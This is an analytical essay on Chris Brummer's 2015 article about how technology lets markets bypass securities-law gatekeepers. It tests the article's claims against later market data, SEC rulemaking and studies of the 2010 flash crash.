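# Chris Brummer's "Disruptive Technology and Securities Regulation" (2015) and how its analysis has aged

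## The article and the system of gatekeepers it describes

*Disruptive Technology and Securities Regulation* is a 2015 article in the Fordham Law Review by Chris Brummer, a professor at Georgetown University Law Center. It deals with American securities law, the rules for selling and trading stocks, bonds and similar investments. Since the 1930s that law has worked largely through intermediaries, such as the exchanges where shares trade and the brokers who handle customers' orders. The government registers and supervises these intermediaries, which Brummer calls gatekeepers, so that they will protect investors and keep markets honest. He argues that computers and the internet now let buyers and sellers bypass the gatekeepers, and with them much of the government's supervision.

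Brummer had experience inside some of these institutions. His curriculum vitae (Brummer, 2021) lists a 2008–09 fellowship at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, and seven years on the Nasdaq exchange's delistings panel. From 2013 to 2015 he also sat on the National Adjudicatory Council, the appeals body of the brokerage industry's self-regulator. According to his Brookings profile, *Chris Brummer*, he founded and runs Bluprynt, a compliance platform for blockchain transactions. This gives him a business interest in an idea he was already urging in 2015, that technology can do some of the work of compliance.

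The article is legal history and theory. Brummer includes a few charts but no statistical study of his own, and he relies for much of his account of automated trading on *Dark Pools* (2012), a book by the journalist Scott Patterson. The book is a good source on who built which trading system and why, but a weaker one on how common a practice was or what it cost investors. Some of the article's more alarming passages, about exchanges that quietly favored fast traders, rely heavily on the book.

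### The New Deal framework

Americans who bought shares in the 1920s had little reliable information about them. State securities laws were weak, companies' prospectuses were often misleading, and brokers earned a commission on whatever they could sell. After the crash of 1929 and a Senate investigation, Congress passed two statutes that still govern the field. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new securities to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which also created the SEC, covers the trading that follows.

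Before a public offering, the company issuing the securities must file a registration statement describing its business and finances. The SEC generally reviews it, and buyers can sue if it contains false statements. Under a 1954 compromise, the company may begin marketing the securities once it has filed, but may not sell them until the registration takes effect. It must then report regularly for as long as it stays public. According to Brummer, a company came under these disclosure duties by selling to the public, by listing on an exchange or, from 1964, by growing large enough and reaching 500 shareholders. A company could avoid registration through a private placement, meaning a sale to a small group of sophisticated investors, but those investors demanded better terms because the securities were hard to resell.

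Broker-dealers have to register. A broker trades securities for customers and a dealer trades for itself; many firms do both. Those that traded away from the exchanges also had to hold minimum capital and join the National Association of Securities Dealers, a self-regulatory body founded in 1939 that later became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Both the association and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) told their members to know their customers. A broker who recommended a stock needed reasonable grounds to believe it suited the customer's finances and needs.

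An exchange is an organized market that brings together orders to buy and sell the securities it lists. The NYSE already vetted companies that wanted a listing, but it enforced its standards loosely. Felix Frankfurter, then a Harvard law professor advising President Roosevelt, wrote in 1934 that the exchanges had had ample time to regulate themselves and were incapable of it. Starting that year, exchanges had to register with the SEC, which could also change or add to many of their rules.

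Brummer describes the strategy as the "dragooning" of intermediaries into public service. An agency with too few staff to watch every investor can still watch the firms and exchanges that nearly every trade has to pass through.

One of Brummer's own examples suggests that the gatekeepers did not always do this work well. He lists the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose managers invented a network of fictitious firms to inflate its earnings, among the scandals that led to the two Acts. But the fraud came to light in December 1938, more than four years after the second Act, when the company was listed on the NYSE, had an outside auditor and had reports on file with the SEC. The harm from bypassing a gatekeeper depends on how much the gatekeeper was catching, and Brummer does not try to measure that.

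### One purchase on the old trading floor

Suppose a customer in 1965 wants to buy a hundred shares of General Electric. The company has already met its own duty by filing the reports the law requires of a listed company.

The customer calls a broker. If the broker recommended the stock, he is subject to the suitability rule and the ban on misleading statements in any sale of securities. If the customer wants to borrow part of the price, a Federal Reserve rule caps the loan. The customer can place a market order, to buy at once at the best available price, or a limit order, to buy only at or below a stated price. The broker sends the order to his firm's trading room, where staff telephone a clerk on the exchange floor. The clerk hands it to a floor broker, who walks it to the post where General Electric trades.

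The specialist, the trader responsible for that stock, stands at the post. He runs the auction, matching buyers with sellers, and keeps a book of limit orders that can't be filled until the stock reaches their price. He is also a market maker, which means he stands ready both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between his two prices. If he bids $100 and asks $100.25, he earns 25 cents on each share he buys and resells at those prices. When no other seller is available, he sells to the customer from his own holdings. This gives the customer liquidity, the ability to trade at once without moving the price much.

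Under section 11(b) of the Exchange Act, a specialist could trade for himself only as far as reasonably necessary to maintain a fair and orderly market, and the exchange expected him to step in when the price jumped or fell erratically. In return, he had a monopoly on making a market in his stock and an advance look at the orders in his book. According to Brummer, the SEC left many of these conflicts of interest alone because it did not want to endanger liquidity on the NYSE, which hosted more than 85 percent of the country's top stocks.

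The exchange had to police its members and listings, and it published prices so that investors elsewhere knew what the stock was worth. In the over-the-counter market, several market makers might compete in the same stock. Their customers had less protection, because no rule required the larger firms to publish quotes or honor the ones they gave.

### The back-office crisis of the 1960s

Once the specialist had made the trade, somebody still had to deliver a paper certificate and collect the money. In the 1960s this part of the system broke down. Brummer, who takes the story almost entirely from Joel Seligman's history of the SEC, reports that average daily volume on the NYSE rose from just under 5 million shares in 1964 to nearly 15 million in December 1968. (He gives the rise as 265 percent. On his own figures volume roughly tripled, a rise of about 200 percent.)

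Clerks worked six and seven days a week, and complaints to the SEC about brokers quadrupled. Firms that hired in a hurry lost output because experienced staff had to stop work to train the newcomers. Some firms that rushed to computerize did worse. Goodbody & Co., the fifth-largest firm on Wall Street, abandoned its manual procedures before the automated ones worked, and survived only by merging. Lehman Brothers came close to collapse. By 1969 more Wall Street brokerages had gone out of business than ever before.

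As a result, the SEC raised the minimum capital for brokerages, which had been as low as $5,000. Congress also gave the SEC the power in 1970 to make self-regulatory bodies inspect their members' financial health, and in 1975 it brought broker-dealers who worked only on exchanges under the same SEC oversight as other broker-dealers.

Brummer offers the episode as a precedent for technology driving legal change, but it fits his argument only loosely. Brokers in 1968 had more customers than they could serve, and investors were not bypassing them. Much of the trouble came from having too little technology that worked, and Congress responded by strengthening the gatekeepers.

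Brummer's account of commissions contains a closer precedent, in which customers went around a gatekeeper two decades before electronic markets took off. NYSE members charged fixed commissions, a monopoly price that fell hardest on the pension funds and other institutions that traded in large blocks, so the institutions began to buy NYSE stocks over the counter or on regional exchanges. The NYSE barred its members from trading its listed stocks elsewhere, the institutions complained, and after a long review the SEC abolished fixed commissions in 1975.

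### The thesis and the three-step method

Computers later made the gatekeepers easier to bypass. A machine could match orders without a trading floor, and a website could introduce a company to investors without an investment bank. Disintermediation usually means cutting out a middleman, but Brummer also uses it to mean losing the regulatory work that the middleman did. A high-speed trading program may supply liquidity more cheaply than a specialist, but its owner has no duty to keep trading when prices fall, a gap that Brummer links to the flash crash of May 2010. He finds the same pattern in public offerings, in exchanges and in the broker-dealers who worked on them, and argues that all three have become less important.

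The argument depends on how the law assigns duties. Most of the duties in the General Electric example attach to a kind of firm, and they lapse when a different kind of firm takes over the job. A duty that attaches to the conduct itself should survive the change. Brummer's observation that the rules against fraud carry over to online markets with little difficulty supports this, since those rules bind anyone who sells a security. Technology therefore removes supervision only where the law has tied a duty to a license that the newcomer does not need.

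For regulators facing a new technology, he proposes a fixed order of questions:

1. Which actor, or which part of the existing system, does the technology bypass?
2. Do other developments or new institutions fill the regulatory gap, or could they? Or do they make it wider?
3. Only then, what rule would serve the regulator's underlying goals in a market that will keep changing?

His discussion of crowdfunding can be read this way, though he does not number the steps there. The JOBS Act of 2012 opened the way for a young company to raise up to $1 million a year from the general public through a website called a funding portal, without an investment bank, an exchange or a broker who has to know the customer. A cap on what each investor may put in, based on income or wealth, partly makes up for their absence. It does not screen out bad ventures, but it limits how much each investor can lose.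 Congress or the SEC could give the portal more duties, but that would raise its costs and might push companies back into private placements, which ordinary investors cannot join. A regulator who began at the third step, by treating the portal as a broker, could easily miss that trade-off.

The second step is the hard one because it requires judging how well the substitute works, and the method includes no way to measure that. This is one reason Brummer recommends pilot programs and innovation hubs, which are meant to give regulators better information before they commit themselves.

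Brummer also distinguishes disruption that starts in technology from disruption that starts in deregulation. Island, an electronic market launched in 1996, is mostly a case of technology, because its programmers let traders deal directly with one another, without a market maker. With Rule 144A, which lets large institutions resell privately placed securities among themselves, the SEC wrote the exemption first and the trading platforms came later. Brummer concedes that the two kinds overlap in virtually every case, but the distinction is still useful because it is misleading to attribute lighter supervision to technology when Congress or the SEC created an exemption on purpose. Deregulation also plays a larger role in his history than his title suggests. He says outright that the most radical potential for change in crowdfunding came from regulatory reform.

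Brummer also sees benefits in disruption. Electronic competition brought commissions down and weakened the NYSE's monopoly. Early computer traders made money from Nasdaq dealers who were slow to update their prices, which forced the dealers to quote more accurately. But he worries that old safeguards for investors and market integrity may disappear before anyone has decided whether to replace them.

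In the abstract, Brummer names clearing systems as gatekeepers alongside exchanges and broker-dealers, but the article doesn't analyze clearing beyond the paperwork of the 1960s. Clearing is the process of working out who owes what to whom after a trade and making sure the cash and securities can change hands. The omission is unfortunate because automation made this gatekeeper more central in American stocks, not less. The industry responded to the paperwork crisis by setting up a central depository in 1973, and trades on and off exchanges still go overwhelmingly through one clearinghouse.

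### Reception

Cristie Ford, a scholar of financial regulation, reviewed a draft of the article in September 2015 for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new work. She recalled that none of the specialists she met on the NYSE floor in the early 2000s seemed to regard electronic trading as a threat to their existence. She praised Brummer's history as engaging and precise. She also drew from it the point that certainty in the law can speed up change, since clearer legal standards for private placements led to more innovation in them.

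Ford's praise carries somewhat less weight because the journal exists to publish favorable reviews and Brummer cites Ford's work in the article. The article is also less "precise" than Ford says. Besides the misplaced McKesson scandal and the wrong percentage, Brummer dates Rule 144A to 1994, although the SEC adopted it in 1990, and Ford repeats the mistake.

Ford, however, wanted to "go further" than Brummer and treat innovation as a first-order regulatory challenge, with regulators anticipating its effects as well as responding to them. Brummer starts from a gatekeeper that is being bypassed or soon will be, which tends to make the regulator react late. Ford would start from innovation as a permanent condition of finance, though in her short review she does not say what a regulator would do differently day to day. She also counts wider regulation, the extension of existing rules to new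 kinds of firm, among Brummer's proposals, but in the published version he presents it mainly as a course that has proved hard to carry out.

Brummer later moved somewhat closer to her view. In *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma*, Brummer and Yadav (2019) argue that regulators of financial technology can achieve at most two of three goals: clear rules, market integrity and innovation. They still discuss disintermediation, but they focus less on the lost duties of the old gatekeepers than on the regulator's ignorance. New firms split financial services into separate pieces and hand old functions to untested technology, which makes the trade-off worse because nobody can yet say how large the risks are.

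In *New Tech v. New Deal*, Saule Omarova (2019), then a law professor at Cornell, describes a bargain settled in the 1930s under which private firms decide where capital goes and public authorities keep the financial system stable. She treats financial technology as a challenge to that whole bargain. Her article points to a weakness in Brummer's method, though it is not a rebuttal of his article. A regulator who considered the bypassed intermediaries one at a time could find a substitute for each and still miss a danger that arises from how the new firms behave together.

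## Market data on whether public offerings, exchanges and brokers were displaced

### Rule 144A and the JOBS Act

Privately placed securities used to be hard to resell because a careless resale could turn the original private sale into an illegal public one. Rule 144A removed much of that risk by letting holders resell immediately to a "qualified institutional buyer", usually an institution with at least $100 million invested in securities. (Brummer gives the threshold as $10 million on one page and $100 million on another; the lower figure applies to dealers.) Typically an investment bank buys the whole issue from the company and resells it to such institutions, so the deal looks much like a public offering without the registration statement.

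Brummer calls this the "real revolution" in private markets. The rule dates from 1990 (SEC order, Federal Register, 2007). *Redefining the Private Placement Market after Sarbanes-Oxley* (Schwieger, 2008) reports that the brokers' association launched an electronic market called PORTAL alongside it that year, whereas Brummer writes that only a trading platform was missing until several companies set out to build one in 2007. PORTAL did not catch on, partly because the technology was cumbersome. Nasdaq reopened it as a website in August 2007, and Goldman Sachs started a rival. Investors who bought on Goldman's platform found few buyers when they wanted to sell, and the first generation of private exchanges closed.

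The market for these securities grew anyway. According to Investment Executive, Nasdaq estimated that companies raised more than $1 trillion in debt and equity under Rule 144A in 2006, the year before the website opened. The exemption evidently mattered much more than the trading technology.

The JOBS Act of 2012 loosened the limits further:

- Companies can advertise a private offering to the world, provided that only accredited investors buy. These are institutions, or people above a set level of income or wealth. (Brummer says the change covered Rules 505 and 506. The title of the SEC release he cites names Rules 506 and 144A.)
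- Under Regulation A, a lighter form of registration, the ceiling rose from $5 million a year to $50 million, and the SEC has since raised it to $75 million.
- A company can have 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not accredited, before it must file public reports. The old limit was 500 of any kind.
- Startups can sell to the general public through funding portals.

The old shareholder limit led Microsoft to go public in 1986, though it didn't need the money. Its employees' stock had spread so widely that the company would soon have had to report publicly anyway.

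### How much companies raise in public and in private

Brummer's headline figures are that American companies raised $162 billion from private investors in 2006 and $154 billion from initial public offerings (IPOs) on the three major exchanges. The second figure cannot be IPOs alone, because the accounting firm PwC counted $48 billion of IPOs on those exchanges that year, according to Financial Mirror's *IPOs in China raise record $62 bln*. Schwieger compares the $162 billion with all the money raised on the exchanges, so the $154 billion presumably includes new stock from companies that were already listed. The $162 billion is probably equity only, because Nasdaq's estimate for debt and equity together is much larger. The corrected claim would be that companies sold slightly more stock privately in 2006 than on the exchanges.

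Current official figures mix stock with bonds, so they do not extend that comparison. They do show which routes companies use. The SEC's *Staff Report* for fiscal year 2025 gives these amounts for the twelve months to June 2025, leaving out investment funds:

| Route | Amount raised |
|---|---|
| IPOs | $47 billion |
| Other registered offerings | $1.4 trillion |
| Rule 144A and offshore sales (calendar 2024) | $1 trillion |
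| Rule 506(b), private placements without advertising | $378 billion |
| Rule 506(c), private placements with advertising | $24 billion |
| Regulation A | $1.2 billion |
| Crowdfunding | $235 million |

By these figures, companies raised about $1.4 trillion each way. The Rule 144A estimate is rough and omits more than $1 trillion raised by issuers of asset-backed securities.

The balance shifts if one sorts the money by type of company instead of type of sale. US public companies raised $1.5 trillion, or 64 percent of what all US companies raised, and private companies raised $840 billion. About a sixth of the public companies' money came from exempt sales, such as those under Rule 144A. These sales avoid the SEC's review of the offering, but buyers could still read the companies' regular public reports.

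An SEC release carried in Mondo Visione's *SEC Publishes Data On Public And Private Offerings, Municipal Advisors, Transfer Agents* (2026) puts offerings under Regulation D, which includes both versions of Rule 506, at $2.4 trillion in 2025. The year's 374 IPOs raised just over $70 billion. But about five-sixths of Regulation D money goes to private equity funds, hedge funds and other pools, according to the SEC staff's figures. These pools then invest it, sometimes in listed shares, so the $2.4 trillion does not measure capital that companies raised privately.

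Brummer's case is strongest for initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells stock to the public. Of the $47 billion raised in IPOs, about $18 billion went to blank-check companies, shells that raise money first and then look for a business to buy. The SEC staff also report that the number of companies listed on US exchanges fell from 6,258 in 2000 to 3,518 in mid-2025. The number of companies still private at least eight years after their first venture capital round quadrupled between 2014 and 2024.

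However, an explanation based on websites and the JOBS Act fits the timing poorly. The number of listed companies had already fallen to 3,874 by 2010, so nearly nine-tenths of the decline came before Congress passed the Act. Mergers between public companies, of which there were roughly 4,000 from 1996 to 2020, explain part of the decline. Brummer also blames the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which fits the dates better than crowdfunding does. Its accounting controls initially cost many companies more than $1.5 million a year.

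Companies raised only about $1 through crowdfunding for every $1,600 they raised under Rule 506(b). The median campaign in 2024 raised $114,000, and only 0.25 percent of the companies with a successful campaign between 2016 and 2024 went on to an IPO. Brummer correctly expected the freedom to advertise private offerings to matter more for online investing than the crowdfunding exemption. Advertised private offerings raised about a hundred times as much as crowdfunding, but still much less than private offerings made without public advertising.

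In May 2026 the SEC proposed two packages of rule changes to make public offerings easier. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Broad Amendments to Registered Offering Framework* (2026) calls them the most coordinated effort in two decades to address the shrinking number of public companies and the high fixed costs that smaller ones bear. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, by Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, explains that more companies could use Form S-3, a short registration form. The SEC is treating the decline in public companies largely as a matter of cost and paperwork, and Brummer's own history supports that explanation better than a technological one.

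### Dark pools and wholesalers

Technology had a more direct effect on trading. An alternative trading system brings together orders from many buyers and sellers, as an exchange does, but a broker-dealer can run one without registering it as an exchange. Some of these systems, such as Island in the 1990s, displayed their orders, while dark pools do not. Brummer describes several kinds of dark pool, drawing on work by the economist Haoxiang Zhu.

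Block-crossing systems serve institutions with large orders. If a pension fund selling 500,000 shares showed its whole order, other traders would lower their bids before the fund had finished selling. Liquidnet's software reads the planned sale from the fund's order management system, searches for a member who wants to buy, and invites the two to negotiate anonymously. Other systems match orders at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer in the public market.

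The pools that large banks built, such as Credit Suisse's Crossfinder and Goldman Sachs's Sigma X, work more like an exchange with hidden orders. They continuously match smaller orders, and the bank's own trading desk may be on the other side. Brummer also counts firms such as Getco and Knight as pools. The term fits them poorly because they were dealers, which accepted or rejected incoming orders for their own accounts and did not match customers with one another.

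The same confusion affects Brummer's main figure. He writes that "off-exchange venues like dark pools and ECNs" hosted 40 percent of US stock trading, citing a January 2014 news report. (ECNs, or electronic communication networks, are systems like Island.) But off-exchange trading also includes trades by dealers called wholesalers. Retail brokers send them small investors' orders, often in return for payment, and the wholesalers fill the orders from their own inventory at the best public price or slightly better. Wholesalers want these orders because small investors seldom know something about the stock that the dealer doesn't.

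In the SEC's breakdown of trading in early 2022, the off-exchange share was again about 40 percent. Alternative trading systems handled roughly a tenth of all share volume, and six wholesalers handled nearly a quarter. By Bloomberg's count, the off-exchange share passed half for the first time in late 2024 and stayed near half in 2025. The exchanges have lost more market share since Brummer wrote, but dark pools accounted for the smaller part of that loss even before the latest rise in off-exchange trading.

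Some of the early challengers joined existing exchanges or became exchanges themselves. The NYSE merged with Archipelago, an electronic network, and Nasdaq bought Instinet's network, in deals announced two days apart in April 2005. Two later networks, BATS and Direct Edge, registered as exchanges. In these cases new technology replaced the trading floor, but trading still took place under an exchange license and its regulatory duties.

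Regulators were also able to enforce the law against dark pools. In 2016 Barclays and Credit Suisse, both on Brummer's list, together paid more than $150 million to settle federal and New York State charges over how they ran and described their pools. Since 2018 the SEC has required stock-trading pools to publish detailed accounts of how they operate. This fills part of the gap in supervision, but it does not require pools to police their members, as exchanges must.

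### How exchanges compete for fast traders

Exchanges that can no longer count on getting the orders have to attract them. Brummer describes three methods, all aimed largely at high-frequency traders.

Under maker-taker pricing, an exchange pays a rebate to the trader whose order was waiting on its books and charges a fee to the trader who accepts it. At a rebate of a fifth of a cent per share, a firm that buys 1,000 shares at $20 and sells them at $20 earns $4 in rebates. Critics say brokers send customers' orders wherever the rebate is best, and that quoted prices mislead because they leave out the fees. Defenders reply that a waiting order is risky, since other traders are most likely to accept it just after news has made its price unfavorable, and that fewer firms would post orders without some compensation. The SEC capped the fee for most stocks at three-tenths of a cent per share, and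 in 2024 it voted to lower the cap to one-tenth of a cent.

Colocation is the rental of space in an exchange's data center, where a shorter cable lets a trader's computer receive prices and send orders sooner than one across town. Exchanges also sell private data feeds, which reach subscribers before the consolidated tape does. The tape is the combined record of prices from all the exchanges. Brummer repeats an allegation from a lawsuit, *Lanier v. BATS Exchange*, that subscribers could get data in one microsecond while the central processor that produces the tape had to wait 1,500. If true, he says, this would violate federal rules. But the trial court dismissed the case in April 2015, and an appeals court affirmed in 2016. The rules forbid an exchange to send data to its private customers before it sends the same data to the processor, but they do not require everyone to receive it at the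 same moment.

Brummer's related complaint, that exchanges designed special order types for favored traders, has better official support. In January 2015, Direct Edge paid $14 million to settle SEC charges that its two exchanges' rules had not properly described how some order types worked, although the exchanges had given certain trading firms fuller information. Exchanges are supposed to police their markets impartially, but these were selling advantages within them. Competition had weakened them as gatekeepers, which is a different problem from traders bypassing them.

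### The fall and rise of brokers

Brummer describes brokers losing work on the exchange floor and taking on new roles elsewhere. Computers took over the work of clerks, floor brokers and specialists, and narrower spreads cut into the income of those who remained. Meanwhile, broker-dealers began to run trading venues, trade at high speed for themselves, and introduce investors to private companies online.

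His best example of a firm that operated without a broker's license is FundersClub, a website that showed startups to accredited investors. Members invested through a fund, which bought a stake in the startup. FundersClub received a share of the fund's profits instead of a commission. AngelList followed with a similar model, in which its funds invested only alongside an experienced "lead angel". Both sites matched investors with investments, much as a broker does, but without charging commission, which is one of the main signs of a broker in American law. Commission also gives a salesman a reason to push any deal that will close, whereas a share of the profits pays only if the investment does well.

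In March 2013 the SEC's staff issued each company a no-action letter, a statement that they would not recommend enforcement if the company did what it had described. Brummer attributes the decision to the SEC, but such letters come from the staff and do not bind the Commission. Under the letters, the funds' managers remained subject to the law on investment advisers, and only accredited investors could join. In Brummer's terms, the platforms avoided one gatekeeper's duties but took on some of another's. He later blurs this point by writing of "144A crowdfunding platforms", although Rule 144A is for large institutions and wealthy individuals do not qualify.

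In stock trading, the gatekeepers became fewer and larger. Brummer notes that roughly five hundred market makers once competed on Nasdaq. In early 2022 two wholesalers, Citadel Securities and Virtu, handled about two-thirds of wholesalers' trading volume. Getco and Knight, the two firms in his third group of dark pools, merged in 2013, and Virtu bought the combined company in 2017. Citadel Securities and Virtu are also designated market makers on the NYSE, the role that replaced the specialist. Both are registered broker-dealers, so the SEC can identify and inspect them. "Disintermediation" is a poor word for this, because a small investor's order still goes through a broker and then a dealer, even if the dealer no longer has all of the specialist's duties.

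Trading has also become cheaper for those investors. When Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting in odd eighths of a dollar, the gap between their buying and selling prices was usually at least 25 cents, or $25 on a hundred shares bought and immediately resold. Decimal pricing cut the smallest possible gap to a cent. The big retail brokers cut commissions on online stock trades to zero in 2019.

Some of the improvement came from automation itself. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the NYSE's 2003 move to automatic quote updates. Because the exchange phased in the change stock by stock, they could separate its effect from other market changes. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads for large stocks, with no clear benefit for small ones. This is good evidence against the view that automation only made markets worse, at least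 for the stocks most people own.

But low costs do not prove that competition among today's dealers is strong. The SEC estimated in 2022 that small investors were losing about $1.5 billion a year because wholesalers did not have to compete for each order. It proposed sending many of those orders to auctions but withdrew the plan in June 2025.

### Attempts to widen the regulatory perimeter

Brummer doubted that regulators could keep up by extending old categories to new firms. The SEC has since tried this several times, with mixed results.

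It succeeded with proprietary trading firms, which trade only with their own money. Under an old exemption, such a firm could register as a broker-dealer, join an exchange, and then trade heavily elsewhere without joining FINRA, the industry body that oversees off-exchange trading. The SEC narrowed the exemption in August 2023, and firms had to comply by September 2024.

In February 2024 the SEC adopted a bolder rule for firms that were not registered at all. It would have counted a firm as a dealer if it regularly showed interest in both buying and selling the same security at or near the best prices, or if it earned its revenue mainly from spreads or from rebates paid by trading venues. In effect, the SEC wanted a firm's need for a license to depend on what it did in the market. In November 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in *National Association of Private Fund Managers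 v. SEC*. He held that the agency had exceeded its authority, because the Exchange Act distinguishes dealers from traders and the rule nearly eliminated that distinction. The SEC dropped its appeal in February 2025.

In a third effort, the SEC proposed in January 2022 to widen its definition of "exchange" to include systems that help buyers and sellers find each other and negotiate, even if no one posts a firm order. It later said that the definition could cover some decentralized cryptocurrency platforms. That statement drew heavy opposition, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

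This record mostly supports Brummer, though the main obstacle was more legal and political than technical. The SEC could adequately describe what the new firms did. It succeeded when a firm already held a license and only needed another supervisor, but lost in court when it tried to regulate firms that Congress had arguably left out. Pilot programs and innovation hubs would not have solved this, because understanding a market better does not give an agency more authority over it.

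Tokenized shares raise the same issue. A token is an entry on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, that can represent either the share itself or only a claim on a company that holds the share. In the second case, the buyer may have no vote and depends on that company staying solvent. Some platforms aim to let investors trade tokens directly and around the clock, which would remove gatekeepers such as brokers and clearinghouses. Nasdaq's 2025 proposal would keep the gatekeepers, because tokenized shares would trade alongside ordinary ones and both would settle through the existing central depository.

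## Trading records, incident reports and simulations on speed and systemic risk

### From executing trades to choosing them

Brummer splits the automation of trading into two stages. In the first, computers took over handling orders, but people still chose what to buy and sell. The NYSE's DOT system sent small orders electronically to the specialist, and from 1984 a Nasdaq system let brokers place small investors' orders directly with dealers. In the second stage, programs also chose what to trade, and Brummer describes three of their strategies.

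The simplest strategy is the trigger trade, in which a program watches the market and sends an order after an event such as a share falling to $10. The trader profits by acting before others have changed their prices. Brummer adds that a fast trader can buy shares and resell them at a higher price to institutions "trying to unload large blocks". This must be a slip, since an institution unloading shares is selling them.

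Statistical arbitrage is a bet that two related prices will return to their usual relationship. Suppose the shares of two oil companies have long traded about $10 apart, one at $50 and the other at $40. The first jumps to $53 and the second doesn't move. A trading program borrows 1,000 shares of the first and sells them at $53, and it buys 1,000 shares of the second at $40. Later the prices are $51 and $41. The program buys back the borrowed shares for a gain of $2,000 and sells the others for a gain of $1,000. It would have made the same $3,000 if both shares had fallen, as long as the gap returned to $10. But if the first share had jumped because of a takeover bid, the gap might have widened further and the program would have lost money.

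The third strategy exploits a venue's rules about whose order goes first. In the early 1990s, some venues gave priority to firms that placed large orders, whether or not those orders ever traded. A few traders in their twenties wrote a program called the "Monster Key", which entered much larger orders than they wanted to move them ahead in the queue. A trader who wanted 500 shares might ask for 20,000 and risk having the whole order filled.

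Brummer discusses this under the heading "Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence", but most of what he describes is pre-set instructions. He defines the algorithms as set procedures that respond to new data according to objectives an investor has fixed in advance. He later writes that Regulation NMS, the SEC's 2005 rules linking trading venues, made AI a practical necessity, although the task he has in mind is comparing a stock's price across venues. He also mentions programs that pick out the most relevant data and learn from what other traders do, but he gives no example and does not ask whether they pose different risks from programs that follow pre-set instructions.

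### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Brummer spends only a few paragraphs on how automation could endanger the whole market, and he sees two ways it could. First, fast traders do not have the specialist's duty to keep trading orderly, so they can withdraw their orders within milliseconds when prices fall. Second, faulty code or hardware can make a trading system malfunction or freeze.

His example of the first is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Worries about Greek debt had already pushed the market down that day. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC at the time, reported in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) that the Dow Jones index lost a further 573 points in five minutes and regained 543 in about a minute and a half.

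Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their main report that September. They traced the start of the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program designed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

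High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program counted this trading as volume, so it sold faster just as real buyers were disappearing. By 2:45:28 waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The exchange's computer then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

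In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined the E-mini's trading records for May 6 and the three days before, which identified the buyer's and seller's accounts in every trade. Of the 15,422 accounts active on May 6, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders and 179 as market makers. Both groups bought and sold constantly and held little at the end of the day, but the high-frequency traders traded far more often.

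They concluded that the 16 fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. On the three earlier days, when the price rose one step in a second, these traders bought about 32 more contracts than in a second when it did not change. The market makers tended to trade in the opposite direction. The fast traders were also more likely to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, so slower traders had to accept a worse price.

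Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how the fast traders managed their holdings while prices were falling, which does not quite match Brummer's account of orders that vanish. The fast traders' share of volume was 29 percent, down from 34 on the earlier days, but total volume had doubled, so they traded more contracts than usual. Their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts on any day, so they had never been able to absorb an order as large as the 75,000 contracts the fund wanted to sell. The study covers only one futures contract over four days, and the trading records are confidential, so other researchers probably can't check the results.

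Brummer's account fits individual stocks better. Schapiro told senators that some firms stopped supplying liquidity after prices had fallen sharply, and that many of them, including some high-frequency firms, had no duty to stay. Even so, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 86 percent of securities had lows for the day within 10 percent of their 2:40 p.m. price. Among the rest, the damage was concentrated in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like stocks. The exchanges later canceled trades in 326 securities at prices 60 percent or more from their earlier levels.

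Many of the absurd prices came from market makers who did have a duty to quote. An exchange might require them to post both a buying and a selling price at all times, and some met the rule with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent. They never expected to trade at these prices, but once the other orders had gone, the stub quotes were the best ones left. The duty to quote did little without a limit on how far a quote could be from the market price.

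Brummer's details about the day are unreliable. Citing *World Finance* magazine, he writes that stocks such as Procter & Gamble lost nearly all their value between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. Procter & Gamble fell about 36 percent, according to Schapiro. The stock that traded at a penny was Accenture, as CNNMoney (2010) reported the same day. The fourteen-second window is also wrong, because it comes from the passage on high-frequency trading in futures. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, Procter & Gamble was still falling after futures turned upward at 2:45:28. Brummer's claim that Apple surged to nearly $100,000 could be true of a few freak trades, since stub quotes on the selling side could be that high, but CNNMoney reported that Apple was down 22 percent at its low.

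A further cause emerged only in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing the E-mini market. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities industry's trade body SIFMA, lists spoofing among the causes identified in the 2010 report, but the evidence of spoofing came later. How much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash remains in dispute.

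### Whether a duty to trade would help

Specialists, who did have a duty to buy, also failed in the crash of October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6 percent in a day. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady found that specialists as a group bought shares that Monday, but some sold into the decline. By Tuesday many were short of the capital they needed to meet that duty, and trading stopped in some leading stocks.

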